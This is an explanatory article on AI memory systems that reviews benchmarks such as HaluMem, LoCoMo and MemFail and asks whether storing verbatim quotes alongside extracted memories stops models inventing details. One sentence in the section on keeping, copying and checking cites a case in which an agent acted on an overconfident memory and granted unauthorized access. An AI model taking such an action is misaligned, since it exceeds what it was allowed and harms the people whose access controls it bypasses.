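# Storing verbatim source quotes to stop AI memory systems inventing details

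## How AI memory systems store and recall facts

An AI memory system is software that saves information from past interactions with a language model and later adds the relevant parts to the model's input. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have memory systems, as do many agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through a task over many steps. In many of these systems, a language model writes down short facts from the conversation, which are then used to answer later questions. If a question requires more detail than the facts contain, the answering model may invent what is missing. One proposed defence is to store each fact with the exact words it came from.

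### Why a language model needs outside memory

A language model writes a reply using what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, and the text in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the window as all the text the model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. Nothing from one request carries over to the next. A chat feels continuous because, as Anthropic describes it, the input for each new turn contains the whole conversation so far. A new chat starts without that history unless other software saved it.

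Context windows have become very large. Developers measure them in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans* lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million is roughly 2,500 pages. Many people's entire history with an assistant would fit in that space, so it's fair to ask why anyone would use a separate memory.

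Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, the paper behind a widely used memory system, point out that months of conversation eventually outgrow any context window, and that a relevant remark, such as the user saying they are vegetarian, is surrounded by thousands of tokens about programming. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, adds that the computation needed for attention, which relates each token to the others, grows with the square of the input's length, and that models recall material from the middle of a long input less reliably than from either end.

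*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the second problem. GPT-4o answered 87.0% of questions correctly when given only the chat sessions that contained the answer, and 60.6% when given the full history of about 115,000 tokens. GPT-4o is an old model and current ones may well lose less accuracy, but the cost argument doesn't depend on the model's skill. A bigger context window also doesn't settle what to keep, when to revise it or when to delete it. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats those decisions as what separates memory from a long context or a search tool.

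### The four steps: extract, update, retrieve, answer

In a made-up example, a user is talking to an assistant about renting a flat. In turn 12 the user writes, "I think the deposit was about $400, but check the lease." The memory system stores, "The deposit is $400." Some weeks later, in a new chat, the user asks, "How much is the deposit and when is it due?" The assistant answers, "$400, due at signing," although the user never gave a due date.

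Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaluMem*, split the work of a memory system into four operations. Write $D$ for the conversation, $q$ for the later question, and $E$, $U$, $R$ and $A$ for extracting, updating, retrieving and answering. The answer is then

$$A\big(R(U(E(D)),\,q),\,q\big).$$

The answering model $A$ receives the question and whatever memories $R$ returned, but not $D$. It therefore can't recover details that extraction dropped, or correct those it changed, unless the system keeps some way to consult the conversation.

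During extraction, a language model turns the source text (the original conversation turn or document passage) into extracted memories, which are short statements for later recall. Mem0 does this each time a new pair of messages arrives. Its prompt contains the pair, a running summary of the whole conversation and some earlier messages (ten in the published experiments), and the model returns a list of candidate facts. In the deposit example, this step drops "I think", "about" and "check the lease".

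Updating reconciles the candidates with what the store already holds. For each candidate, Mem0 fetches the ten most similar existing memories and has a language model choose one of four operations: add the new fact, enrich an old one, delete an old one that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing. If the user had come back in turn 40 to say that the lease gives $450, this step should have removed the $400 memory. Updating can also introduce errors, because a model is again deciding what the store will contain. Du warns that one bad write can contaminate the store for many steps afterwards.

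Retrieval finds the memories relevant to a question. Most systems use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system embeds the question and finds the stored items with the closest embeddings. Many systems then use a second, slower model to score each of these items against the question and keep the best, a step called reranking. The pipeline in *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) retrieves 30 candidates by combining embeddings with keyword matching, then uses a reranker to keep 15.

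To answer a question, the system makes an ordinary call to a language model, with the retrieved memories pasted into the prompt above the question. Mem0's published prompt instructs the model to use only the evidence in the memories, keep the answer under five or six words, and be specific. It has no instruction for when the memories don't contain the answer. On the deposit question, the model has only half of what the user asked for, but the prompt still instructs it to be specific.

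Other authors divide the process a little differently (Du describes a loop of writing, managing and reading), but the sequence is much the same. Extraction and updating happen at write time, when the system makes and stores a memory, and retrieval and answering happen at recall time.

### Summaries, extracted memories and verbatim chunks

A summary is the most compressed form of memory a system can store. A model summarizes the older part of a conversation, then later summarizes that summary together with newer material. Each pass drops details that came up only once, which Du calls summarization drift. In his example, a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly survives one round of summarizing but is likely to be gone by the third. A summary of the rental conversation might include only that the user is looking at a flat and has asked about the costs.

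An extracted memory covers less, but in more detail. "The deposit is $400" takes little space to store, is easy to match against a question about deposits, and is short enough that dozens of such memories fit into a prompt. But a model has to predict which parts of the turn will matter before anyone knows the question.

A verbatim chunk is a fixed-length piece of the transcript that the system stores unchanged. An's chunks are 512 characters long and overlap by 100, and no language model runs when the system stores them. Turn 12 has fewer than 60 characters, so a chunk would normally hold all of it and its neighbours, including the hedges. But chunks are bulkier, and most of the text in a retrieved chunk will be irrelevant to the question.

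Wu and colleagues compared these options using histories of about 1.5 million tokens. Replacing the original exchanges with summaries or extracted facts lowered accuracy overall, which they attributed to lost information. However, extracted facts helped with questions that drew on several sessions, possibly because they put scattered information into a uniform format.

Commercial assistants mix these forms. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from 2024, was a list of saved facts. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes its successor, a background process that reads across many chats and keeps rewriting a synthesized memory. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves individual topics as a chat goes on. It can also search old chats, and it then cites the originals in its reply. Each citation is a source link, a stored pointer from a piece of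 remembered information to the place it came from. If someone deletes the original chat, the link no longer works.

### Invented details and omissions

An invented detail, such as "due at signing", is something that the model states at recall, or writes into a memory, that the source text doesn't contain. Researchers sometimes call the recall-time kind hallucinated reconstruction, since the model rebuilds a full account from a partial record. An omission is a detail in the source text that the system didn't store. Chen and colleagues call both "memory hallucination", a common usage but an awkward one here because the two faults need different remedies.

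Memory systems can also invent details when they store a fact. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user says a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider their earlier dislike, and the system stores "Dislikes parrots".

Omissions are easy to find in real products. Wu and colleagues tested two commercial assistants in August 2024 and found that ChatGPT tended to overwrite crucial information as the chat went on, while Coze often failed to record things the user had mentioned only indirectly. OpenAI now compares its old saved memories feature to a person who took a few notes and "forgot everything that wasn't written down".

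Leaving out details when a memory is written also makes invention at recall more likely. In the deposit example, the user's sentence gave a figure, indicated that it was uncertain, and named the lease as the document that would settle it, but the stored memory has only the figure. With the full sentence, a model asked about the due date has an obvious reply, which is that the user should look at the lease. "The deposit is $400" provides no such cue, so the model is left to guess from general knowledge about renting, where deposits are often due at signing. The guess is plausible and might be true, but the user can't tell that it came from the model's training and not from memory.

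The right response to the second half of the question is abstention: answering that the stored information doesn't settle it.

A grounding quote is a word-for-word excerpt of the source text that sits in the same record as the extracted memory. An's CogCanvas system has a field for one, with the stated purpose of limiting hallucination. Its records also hold a type, the content, the speaker's role, the turn number, an embedding and a confidence score. Leaving out the last two, the deposit memory would look like this:

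| Field | Without a grounding quote | With a grounding quote |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Key fact | Key fact |
| Content | The deposit is $400. | The deposit is $400. |
| Speaker | User | User |
| Turn | 12 | 12 |
| Grounding quote | (no such field) | "I think the deposit was about $400, but check the lease." |

The quote brings back the hedge and the mention of the lease. It doesn't supply a due date, because there never was one.

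### How LoCoMo and LongMemEval test memory

Most published results on memory systems come from two question-answering benchmarks. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced the older one, LoCoMo. Pairs of language-model agents, each with a persona and a timeline of life events, generated its conversations over many sessions, and human annotators then checked and edited them. The version An used has 10 conversations of about 300 turns each and 1,986 questions. Some questions require a single fact, while others require combining several facts or reasoning about dates. The last category has 446 adversarial questions, which a system should refuse to answer because the conversation doesn't contain the answer.

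Those 446 questions are the closest to the deposit case, and many papers leave them out. Chhikara and colleagues dropped them because they lack reference answers. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) dropped them because most of the systems it compares don't support them, and *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) did so because they fall outside the standard setting. The remaining 1,540 questions are all meant to be answerable, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a system can detect when it lacks an answer.

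LongMemEval, by Wu and colleagues, is closer to how people use an assistant. It has 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between a user and an assistant. Each history comes in two versions, one of about 115,000 tokens and one of about 1.5 million. The simulated user mentions facts in passing, for example by asking for help with car insurance instead of announcing a new car. The questions cover extracting information, reasoning across sessions, reasoning about time, handling updated facts, and abstention. Only 30 of the 500 test abstention, each built on a false premise. The shorter version is also dated, because a current context window can hold its whole history several times over.

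Both benchmarks need a way to mark free-text answers. Counting shared words works badly because it gives "Alice is born in July" a high score when the reference answer is "Alice was born in March", as Chhikara and colleagues point out. So researchers use a language-model judge, a separate model that takes the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, and labels the system's answer correct or incorrect. Wu and colleagues report that their judge's labels match those of human experts over 97% of the time, and An reports 95% agreement with people on a sample of 100 questions.

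Agreement on typical answers doesn't rule out a blind spot, so *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) tested a judge setup from published evaluations on a deliberately wrong but on-topic answer to each of the 1,540 questions. The judge accepted 62.81% of them. It caught a wrong name or date about 89% of the time, but mostly accepted vague answers that had the right topic and no details. The judge prompt in the Mem0 paper shows how this can happen, since it instructs the judge to be "generous" and to count an answer as correct if it touches on the same topic as the reference. The audit also found 99 errors in the answer key. In one, the expected answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation contains only "this beauty" and a caption about a red sports car.

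A generous judge makes invented details especially hard to count. If the reference answer to the deposit question were "$400", the judge would very probably accept "$400, due at signing", even though the due date was invented. HaluMem, the benchmark of Chen and colleagues, avoids some of this problem by checking extraction, updating and answering separately, and by counting wrong or fabricated answers separately from answers that are missing because the memory was never there.

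## How often memory systems invent details, and at which step

HaluMem is the best available evidence on where invented details come from because it scores each step separately. Chen and colleagues made up 20 users whose careers, relationships and tastes change over the years, and used language models to write their lives as long conversations with an assistant. The benchmark has 14,948 memory points (short annotated statements to compare a system's memories with) and 3,467 questions. Each user's history is about 160,000 tokens in the medium version. The long version pads the same histories to a million tokens with unrelated questions about facts and mathematics. Human annotators checked 700 sessions of the medium version and rated 95.7% of the items correct, so gaps of a few points between systems don't mean much.

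### What goes wrong at extraction and updating

Each system takes in the sessions in order. After each one, GPT-4o compares what the system stored with the memory points. It marks how many of the points the system captured, and how many of the stored memories the conversation supports, with partial credit for a memory that mixes supported and unsupported content. It then sorts updates and answers into correct, hallucinated and omitted. These are the results for the medium version, in percent:

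| System | Memory points captured | Accuracy of stored memories | Updates: correct / hallucinated / omitted | Answers: correct / hallucinated / omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 25.5 / 0.5 / 74.0 | 53.0 / 19.2 / 27.8 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3 | 61.9 | 24.5 / 0.3 / 75.2 | 54.7 / 19.3 / 26.1 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 5.2 / 0.6 / 94.3 | 35.3 / 30.0 / 34.7 |
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 62.1 / 0.4 / 37.5 | 67.2 / 15.2 / 17.6 |
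| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 16.4 / 1.2 / 82.5 | 54.1 / 22.2 / 23.7 |
| Zep | – | – | 47.3 / 0.4 / 52.3 | 55.5 / 21.9 / 22.6 |

Zep has no extraction scores because its interface can't list every memory from a session. MemOS gives the most correct answers, but several of the benchmark's authors also wrote the MemOS paper.

About 40% of what most of these systems store appears to be wrong, and some of it certainly is. One example is the "Dislikes parrots" memory. In another, the assistant wrongly recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user replies by thanking "Linda and Joseph", but the system stores Mark.

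But the 40% figure is less reliable than it looks. Of Mem0's 16,291 memories, 10,556 are on subjects that the answer key covers, and 86.3% of those are accurate, which Chen and colleagues report separately as target precision. Since overall accuracy is 60.9%, only about 14% of the other 5,735 can have been scored as accurate. Mem0 may often invent details when it stores things the annotators didn't think worth keeping. The judge may also be too strict with memories that have no counterpart in the key, for example because Mem0 drew on an earlier session that the judge couldn't see. The choice of metric greatly affects how bad the problem seems. *NLPG* (2026), a paper on training agents, lists Mem0's "Memory Accuracy" on HaluMem as 86.26, which is the target precision.

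Longer histories worsened systems' performance in different ways. In the long version, Mem0 captured only 3.2% of the memory points. Supermemory captured more than it did with shorter histories (53.0%), but the accuracy of its memories fell to 29.7%.

HaluMem also contains 2,648 distractors, which are false statements about the user that the assistant makes and the user doesn't confirm. In the medium version, Memobase stored 19% of them and MemOS 55%. An exact quote wouldn't expose this kind of error, because the false statement is in the transcript.

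Updating looks much safer, with hallucination rates around 1% or lower. Chen and colleagues warn that these rates may be falsely reassuring, because few memories reach the update step and a system can't revise a fact it never stored. Among updates that were either correct or hallucinated, the hallucinated share is 0.7% for MemOS but nearly 10% for Memobase. The Mem0 figures describe an older design. According to Mem0's *memory evaluation*, extraction now takes a single pass and only adds facts.

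A category such as "omitted" can also hide damage to individual details. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) recorded every operation in four memory setups and traced each of 160 failures to its earliest decisive fault. Mem0 dropped fine details at extraction, and during updates it sometimes changed a memory's timestamp but not its content. The date is then invented, although the rest of the memory is sound.

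### What goes wrong in the answers

On HaluMem-Medium, 15% to 30% of the memory systems' answers were hallucinated and 18% to 35% were omissions. When a system got a question wrong, it gave false information 41% to 49% of the time. GPT-4o wrote every answer from 20 retrieved memories (or a length-limited extract for Memobase), and a newer model might do better.

The judge applies the label "hallucinated" broadly, to any answer that contradicts the reference answer or gives a definite fact where the reference answer is "unknown". An answer that both omits something and invents something counts as hallucinated, so "$400, due at signing" would rightly count. But if the user had later corrected the deposit to $450 and the system had missed it, a plain "$400" would also count, even though it is out of date rather than invented. Another 746 questions require the system to apply what it knows about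 the user's tastes to a new situation. One asks what physical activity Martin might want to try next, and the reference answer is "Other extreme sports". A different suggestion could be a poor inference rather than a false memory.

The questions most like the missing due date are 828 about details that never came up in the conversation. All the systems did comparatively well on these and on questions with a false premise. This is mildly reassuring, but it also means that many of the hallucinated answers must come from questions that the conversation did answer.

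More accurate memories don't seem to be enough to stop hallucinated answers. *MemReader* (2026) trained small models to extract memories, and these captured 88% to 97% of the memory points with an accuracy of 91% to 96%. Yet about 28% of the final answers were hallucinated, more than with plain Mem0. The comparison with Mem0 isn't fair, because GPT-4.1-mini answered and judged for the new models, while the figures for the older systems are reused from tests with GPT-4o. MOSAIC, the system in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), had a lower extraction accuracy of 72.0%, but only 10.2% of its answers were hallucinated.

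### The study that found almost no hallucination

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, got a hallucination rate of about 1%. They wanted to know whether the way a system writes its memories matters more than the way it finds them. They therefore built every combination of three ways of writing and three ways of retrieving, and ran all nine on the 1,540 answerable LoCoMo questions with GPT-5-mini. Each question came with five retrieved items. The "hybrid" method combines embeddings and keyword matching, with GPT-5.2 as the reranker. Accuracy, in percent, was:

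| What the system stores | Embeddings | Keywords | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks of three turns | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts, as in Mem0 | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| One summary per session | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |

Averaged over the writing methods, accuracy ranges from 57.1% to 77.2% depending on the retrieval method, a difference of 20 points. The gap between the best and worst writing methods is 7.8 points with embeddings and with the hybrid method, and 13.3 points with keywords, which doesn't quite match the 3 to 8 points that Yuan and colleagues report. Retrieval still has the larger effect on average. Under every retrieval method, storing raw text without any model calls was at least as accurate as extracting facts.

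They then sorted the wrong answers by type. Retrieval failures, where the model didn't receive enough information to answer, affected 11% to 46% of all questions. Utilization failures, where the model answered incorrectly despite having at least one relevant memory in the prompt, affected 4% to 8%. Hallucinations affected 0.4% to 1.4%.

The last figure is low because an answer counts as a hallucination only if it directly contradicts the memories the model received. "Due at signing" doesn't contradict "The deposit is $400", so it wouldn't count. It would most likely count as a retrieval failure, a category that also covers cases where the stored memory lacked the detail needed to answer. The prompt makes such guesses more likely because it includes an instruction to point out when the memories fall short, "but still try your best". The study also leaves out LoCoMo's unanswerable questions,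 so the test wouldn't include a question about a due date that nobody ever gave.

The 1% rate shows that a model rarely contradicts the right information outright when that information is in its prompt. This is encouraging for any defence that puts more of the source text in the prompt. The exact rate deserves less weight because penfieldlabs found errors in LoCoMo's answer key.

### How MemFail separates loss from invention

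*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) contains questions designed to make particular steps of a memory system fail. In one example, a short essay mentions that a character called Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10, and the question gives his motivation as 5. The model can't answer properly if the system stored the habit without the threshold. Other tasks test whether a system keeps several compatible preferences, links facts stored in separate conversations, and tells two people apart.

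For each memory needed to answer a question, a judge model checks, in order, whether any trace of the information is in the store, whether the critical details survived, whether the system retrieved the memory, and whether the answering model used it correctly. The first check that fails determines the error category. On 100 examples graded by hand, the judge's category matched the human graders' 98.4% of the time.

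None of the benchmark's categories covers invention, but its published examples contain plenty of it. In Thorne's case, one surviving memory was about a motivation chart and the times when his focus spikes. The model answered that he probably wouldn't start a full build but "might tinker or do a small related task". No retrieved memory suggests that he does this. The benchmark counts the answer as a summary failure because the threshold had already been lost.

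In another example, which counts as a storage failure, an essay claimed that fortune cookies come from Los Angeles, but the system retrieved nothing and the model answered San Francisco, presumably from its training. A third example, about a dog named Nacho who barks at passersby only from the upstairs balcony, counts as a reasoning failure. The right memories were in the prompt, but the model still predicted that Nacho, who was downstairs, would probably bark, because "he often goes up to the balcony".

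So filling a gap with something plausible can appear under three different labels. Most of these gaps arose before the model began to answer. Garg and colleagues tested Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem, and found that almost all failures came from bad summaries or missed retrievals, except that Mem0 also failed to store many details from long texts. Reasoning failures were rare, apart from questions that named the wrong person. On those questions, retrieving more memories brought in more facts about other people, and the model sometimes said it didn't remember the person and then described someone else's habits. Giving the memory systems a stronger internal model helped little and sometimes made them worse.

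For comparison, the researchers also ran a system that stores each conversation word for word. It did best on conditions like Thorne's, which summaries tend to damage. It did worst when the answer depended on several scattered facts, because it still had to find them all, and storing the exact words doesn't help with that.

### Why the published rates disagree

*MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a medical benchmark, reports a far higher rate than HaluMem or the LoCoMo study. It looked only at wrong answers and measured how often the model had answered confidently instead of abstaining. This happened in 60% to 92% of wrong answers, depending on the memory system. The rate was about 72% even when the system retrieved passages of raw text, though those searches often missed the relevant passage.

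Much of the disagreement is about what to count and what to divide by. The last column below converts each rate to a share of the wrong answers:

| Benchmark | What counts as a hallucination | Published rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluMem-Medium, original systems | The answer contradicts the reference, or gives a fact where the reference is "unknown" | 15–30% of all answers | 41–49% |
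| LoCoMo, nine combinations | The answer contradicts the retrieved memories | 0.4–1.4% of all answers | 1–6% |
| MedMemoryBench | The answer is wrong and the model didn't abstain | 60–92% of wrong answers | 60–92% |

The questions and models still differ after the conversion, so the last column isn't a ranking. But it does show that "about 1%" and "about 70%" measure different things.

Studies also assign the same error to different steps. Yuan and colleagues assign it to the point where the failure shows up and admit that they don't measure loss at write time separately. Deng and colleagues look for the earliest faulty operation, as does *MemDoctor* (2026), which points out that a system can retrieve a faulty memory and cite it as valid evidence. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) avoids the labelling problem by swapping in perfect components. Let $A_1$ be the normal accuracy, $A_2$ the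 accuracy with perfect retrieval from the same store, and $A_3$ the accuracy when the model receives the needed information directly. The total error then splits into

$$1-A_1=\underbrace{(A_3-A_2)}_{\text{writing}}+\underbrace{(A_2-A_1)}_{\text{retrieval}}+\underbrace{(1-A_3)}_{\text{use}}.$$

This method clearly identifies the weak step, but it doesn't distinguish an invented answer from "I don't know", because both lower accuracy.

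All of these methods probably miss some invented details, because they count a correct guess as a correct answer. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites a test in which models answered 70% to 85% of "memory" questions about real people or things from their training alone. Private facts are harder to guess, but if a model made up that the deposit was due at signing and happened to be right, none of these benchmarks would detect the invention.

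### How many errors a stored quote could reach

A grounding quote is stored with a memory, so it can help only if the system made a memory from the right passage and then retrieved that memory. No study reports how many errors meet both conditions, but the figures above are enough to estimate a rough upper limit.

On HaluMem-Medium, Mem0 got 47 of every 100 questions wrong, 28 by omission and 19 by hallucination. If stored quotes fixed every hallucinated answer and none of the omissions, they would remove 41% of the errors. The actual share could be lower, because some of the 19 hallucinations will come from stale facts, distractors or searches that found nothing relevant. It could also be slightly higher, because the judge counts incomplete answers as omissions, and a quote might supply the missing part.

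The LoCoMo study gives a similar figure. With extracted facts and hybrid retrieval, 22.7% of answers were wrong. Contradictions and utilization failures, where a relevant memory was already in the prompt, account for 7.6 points. The other 15.1 points are retrieval failures, some of which happened because the extracted fact contained too little detail. With hybrid retrieval, raw chunks had 3.7 points fewer retrieval failures than extracted facts, which is a crude estimate of the failures caused by extraction. Adding that to the 7.6 points gives 11.3, or half of all errors. The same calculation gives 43% for embedding retrieval and 30% for keyword retrieval.

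Storing quotes could therefore prevent up to about half of the errors in principle. The real share is probably a good deal smaller, because both estimates assume that the quote contains the needed words and that the model uses them properly. Most of the other errors are failures to store or find the information. Mem0 failed to capture 57% of HaluMem's memory points, and where it stored nothing, there is no record to attach a quote to.

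## The argument that a stored quote prevents invention

Stored quotes could address up to about half of a memory system's errors, assuming they work. The first versions of An's paper, from January 2026, argued that they do, and presented CogCanvas as a way to preserve a user's exact words through a long conversation. An has since argued that extracted memories shouldn't replace the original text. The January argument still deserves full consideration because newer systems also rely on stored quotes.

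### What a CogCanvas record contains

CogCanvas has a language model (GPT-4o-mini in the experiments) read the conversation and write extracted memories with a fixed set of fields:

$$\text{record}=(\text{type},\ \text{content},\ \text{quote},\ \text{speaker},\ \text{embedding},\ \text{turn},\ \text{confidence})$$

The type is one of eight labels. Five (decision, to-do, key fact, reminder and insight) suit conversations about work. The other three, which An added for conversations about people, are personal attribute, event and relationship.

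The content is the model's own statement of the fact. It has to make sense without the surrounding conversation, so the model replaces words like "we" with names. In one of the prompt's examples, "We've been friends for 4 years" becomes "User and Melanie have been friends for 4 years".

The prompt labels the quote field "citation" and includes an instruction, marked as critical, to fill it with an "EXACT quote from dialogue".

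A reader can use the speaker and turn fields to find where to look in the transcript. CogCanvas computes the embedding from the content, not the quote, so the extra words in the quote don't help an embedding search find the record. If someone asks which document the user meant to check, "The deposit is $400" is a poor match, even though the quote stored with it contains the answer.

The confidence score is the extracting model's rating of its own extraction, not a measure of how sure the speaker was. The deposit memory could have a score of 0.95 even though the user said "I think".

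In the January version, An claims the quote works by "preventing hallucinated reconstructions". The latest version uses a weaker phrase, "to limit hallucination". The idea is that a model with the user's own sentence in its prompt has much less to reconstruct.

### Keeping, copying and checking

The claim combines three different benefits, and a quote can provide one of them without the others.

The simplest argument is that a quote keeps words that the memory dropped. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) compared stored text with the reference answers to benchmark questions, and found that extracted facts lost 14.5% more of the answers' tokens than the original dialogue did. Counting tokens is a crude measure, since a paraphrase can keep the meaning while changing the words. But sometimes the lost words are the ones that limited a claim. In an example from *Manufactured Confidence* (2026),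 extraction removed a hedge that a quote would have kept, turning a casual remark into a confident, dated statement. An agent acted on that statement and granted unauthorized access.

A quote also gives the answering model a phrase to copy from the prompt, which should be easier than working out what someone probably said. This only helps if the source text contains the answer. In the deposit example there is no due date to copy, so the most a quote can do is show that the excerpt doesn't include one. The model then has to recognize that the date is missing and abstain. The quote alone also can't establish that the user never gave a due date, because the user could have given one three turns after the excerpt.

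Finally, a quote lets a person or a program check the memory. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) describes a system that checks each memory at write time. It matches the memory to the most relevant turn of the conversation, then uses natural language inference, which tests whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Memories that follow from the turn stay as they are. The system splits the others into single facts and tests each one again, and a language model revises or discards any that fail. A stored quote would remove the need to search for the right turn and would record which words the extracting model relied on.

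CogCanvas's prompt shows why it is worth checking memories against their source quotes. To help later searches, the prompt instructs the model to name the country whenever a city comes up, even if the speaker gave only the city, so "visited Paris" becomes "visited France (Paris)". If the user had been to Paris, Texas, the model would have invented a country by following its instructions. Comparing the memory with the stored quote would show that the user never mentioned France, but someone still has to make that comparison.

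### The five conditions

Put as an argument, the proposal has five premises:

1. Capture: the store contains a quote with the words that settle the question.
2. Exactness: the quote matches the source text word for word.
3. Support: the quote, read in context, is enough to make the memory beside it true.
4. Use: the quote reaches the answering model, which bases its answer on the quote and abstains if the quote doesn't settle the question.
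5. A sound source: the passage that the quote comes from is itself reliable.

If all five premises hold, the answer contains only what is in a reliable passage, so it cannot include an invented detail. The logic seems sound, but the argument still needs evidence of how often all five are true together. Any one of them can fail while the others appear to hold.

Suppose the system had quoted only "the deposit was about $400". Those words are exact and support a memory about the amount, but they omit the mention of the lease, so the system couldn't use them to answer a question about where to confirm the figure. If the stored quote were "I think the deposit was $400", the extracting model would have dropped "about" from a supposedly verbatim quote, making the amount look more certain than it was.

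It is easy to mistake a quote that matches its source for proof that the memory is correct. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats the two separately. At recall time, the system builds evidence cards, each with a claim and a verbatim span from the source, and a program scores how closely the span matches the text it cites. Spans above a threshold count as verified, and the system flags the rest but keeps them. Li and colleagues point out that this establishes "quotation fidelity rather than logical entailment". For example, a card could claim that the lease sets the deposit at $400 and quote the user's sentence exactly, but still be wrong because the user hadn't checked the lease.

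Whether the quote supports the memory matters even if the model can read both. When the memory is wrong and the quote is right, a good model might follow the quote, but the prompt still contains a tidy, confidently worded memory next to a messier quote that contradicts it. The defence depends on the model following the quote every time.

A model can fail to use its memories properly even when everything in the store is correct. The model that predicted Nacho the dog would bark downstairs, for example, had the right memories in its prompt. Failing to retrieve a memory also counts as a failure of use.

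The last premise is needed because models write some of the source text, including HaluMem's distractors. A system that faithfully repeats a user's false statement hasn't invented anything, but CogCanvas also extracts memories from the assistant's replies, so an assistant's guess about the due date can enter the store with an exact quote attached. The speaker field would show that the guess came from the assistant, but this helps only if the answering model uses that information.

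Write $C_1$ to $C_5$ for the five conditions. The chance that a quote protects a given answer is

$$P(\text{protected})=P(C_1)\,P(C_2\mid C_1)\,P(C_3\mid C_1,C_2)\,P(C_4\mid C_1,C_2,C_3)\,P(C_5\mid C_1,\dots,C_4)$$

Each factor is the probability that a condition holds given that the earlier ones do, so the formula doesn't require the conditions to be independent. If every factor were 0.95, for example, the product would be $0.95^5\approx 0.77$, and the quote would fail to protect nearly one answer in four. For overall protection of 0.95, each factor would have to be about 0.99.

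The weakest factor matters most. If one of the five is 0.6 and the others stay at 0.95, the product drops to 0.49. Raising one of the strong factors to 1 then brings the product only to 0.51, while raising the weak one to 0.8 brings it to 0.65. A developer who works only on checking that quotes are exact could therefore gain very little if most failures happen at capture or use.

Studies usually report how often one condition holds across all their data, and rarely give rates in this conditional form. If each of the five conditions held 95% of the time when measured separately, all five could hold together anywhere from 75% of the time, if the failures never overlapped, to 95%, if they always did. Some overlap is likely, because a vague remark is hard both to capture and to quote in a way that supports a clear memory. An unprotected answer also isn't necessarily wrong, since the model may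 still abstain or guess correctly. The product is therefore more useful for showing where protection can fail than for predicting an error rate.

### The planted-fact tests

An's main early evidence was a test with 50 synthetic conversations of 50 turns each. Each conversation contains four decisions, key facts or reminders planted at known turns. In the published example, these are turns 3, 5, 7 and 9, followed by filler. At turn 40 the test discards all but the five most recent turns. It asks its questions after that, so a system has to answer from whatever it stored.

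There are two scores. Recall counts a fact as retained if the answer is a close enough match to it, with a word-level similarity of at least 0.80. Exact match requires the reference answer to appear word for word within the system's answer, ignoring capitals and punctuation. With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, the results were as follows, in percent:

| System | What it keeps | Recall | Exact match |
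|---|---|---|---|
| CogCanvas | Extracted memories with quotes | 97.5 | 93.0 |
| Plain retrieval | Verbatim chunks | 93.5 | 89.5 |
| GraphRAG | A graph of entities, with summaries of its clusters | 83.5 | 70.0 |
| Summarization | A running summary and the last five turns | 19.0 | 14.0 |
| Truncation | The last five turns | 12.5 | 7.0 |

The abstract and introduction of the January version mislabel summarization's 19.0% recall as exact match. Its exact-match score is 14.0%. The error makes summaries look a little better than they were but doesn't change the overall conclusion.

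In turn 3 of one conversation about programming, the user asked the assistant to "use type hints everywhere" (type hints are notes in the code that give the kind of value each variable should hold). After the early turns were gone, the system with summaries answered, "The user prefers a consistent code style with type hints." CogCanvas answered, "please use type hints everywhere". The summary kept the topic but lost "everywhere", which to a programmer makes the request a rule with no exceptions rather than a general preference.

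A harder version of the test uses questions that combine two or three planted facts, such as why someone made a certain decision. An answer passes if it contains at least 80% of the expected keywords. CogCanvas passed 81.0% of the time, plain retrieval 55.5% and summarization never. Part of that lead may come from the settings for plain retrieval. When An later doubled the chunk length, plain retrieval's pass rate rose from 52.5% in a repeat run to 63.0%. CogCanvas was still well ahead, so keeping each fact in its own record does seem to help when a question needs several of them.

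### Why the results don't isolate the quote

The comparison with summaries shows a larger gap, but the comparison with plain retrieval is more informative. Plain retrieval stored chunks of the transcript, with no extracted memories or quote field, yet it came within four points of CogCanvas on both recall and exact match. Those gaps amount to eight and seven facts, respectively, out of the 200 planted. Repeat runs of the same configuration on this test differed by 1 to 3.7 points, so chance could account for much of the difference. CogCanvas also had a reranker and links between records, which plain retrieval lacked. The test gives good evidence that keeping the original wording matters, but very little evidence that a quote field is the best way to keep it.

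It also doesn't test for invention. Exact match rewards a system for retaining the right words and doesn't penalize it for adding others, so "$400, due at signing" would pass here too. Every question was about a planted fact, so there were none that a system should have declined to answer. A system that made up a wrong answer got the same score as one that said it didn't have the answer. Even in the type hints case, the summary left out a word, and the system's answer contained nothing invented.

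The planted facts were also easy to extract. Each was a clear statement of a kind that CogCanvas already had a label for, and each fitted into one record. Facts in ordinary conversation are often harder to extract, because people spread them over several turns or mention them only in passing. The January version of the paper acknowledges that synthetic data could bias the results and that extraction limits what the system can recall.

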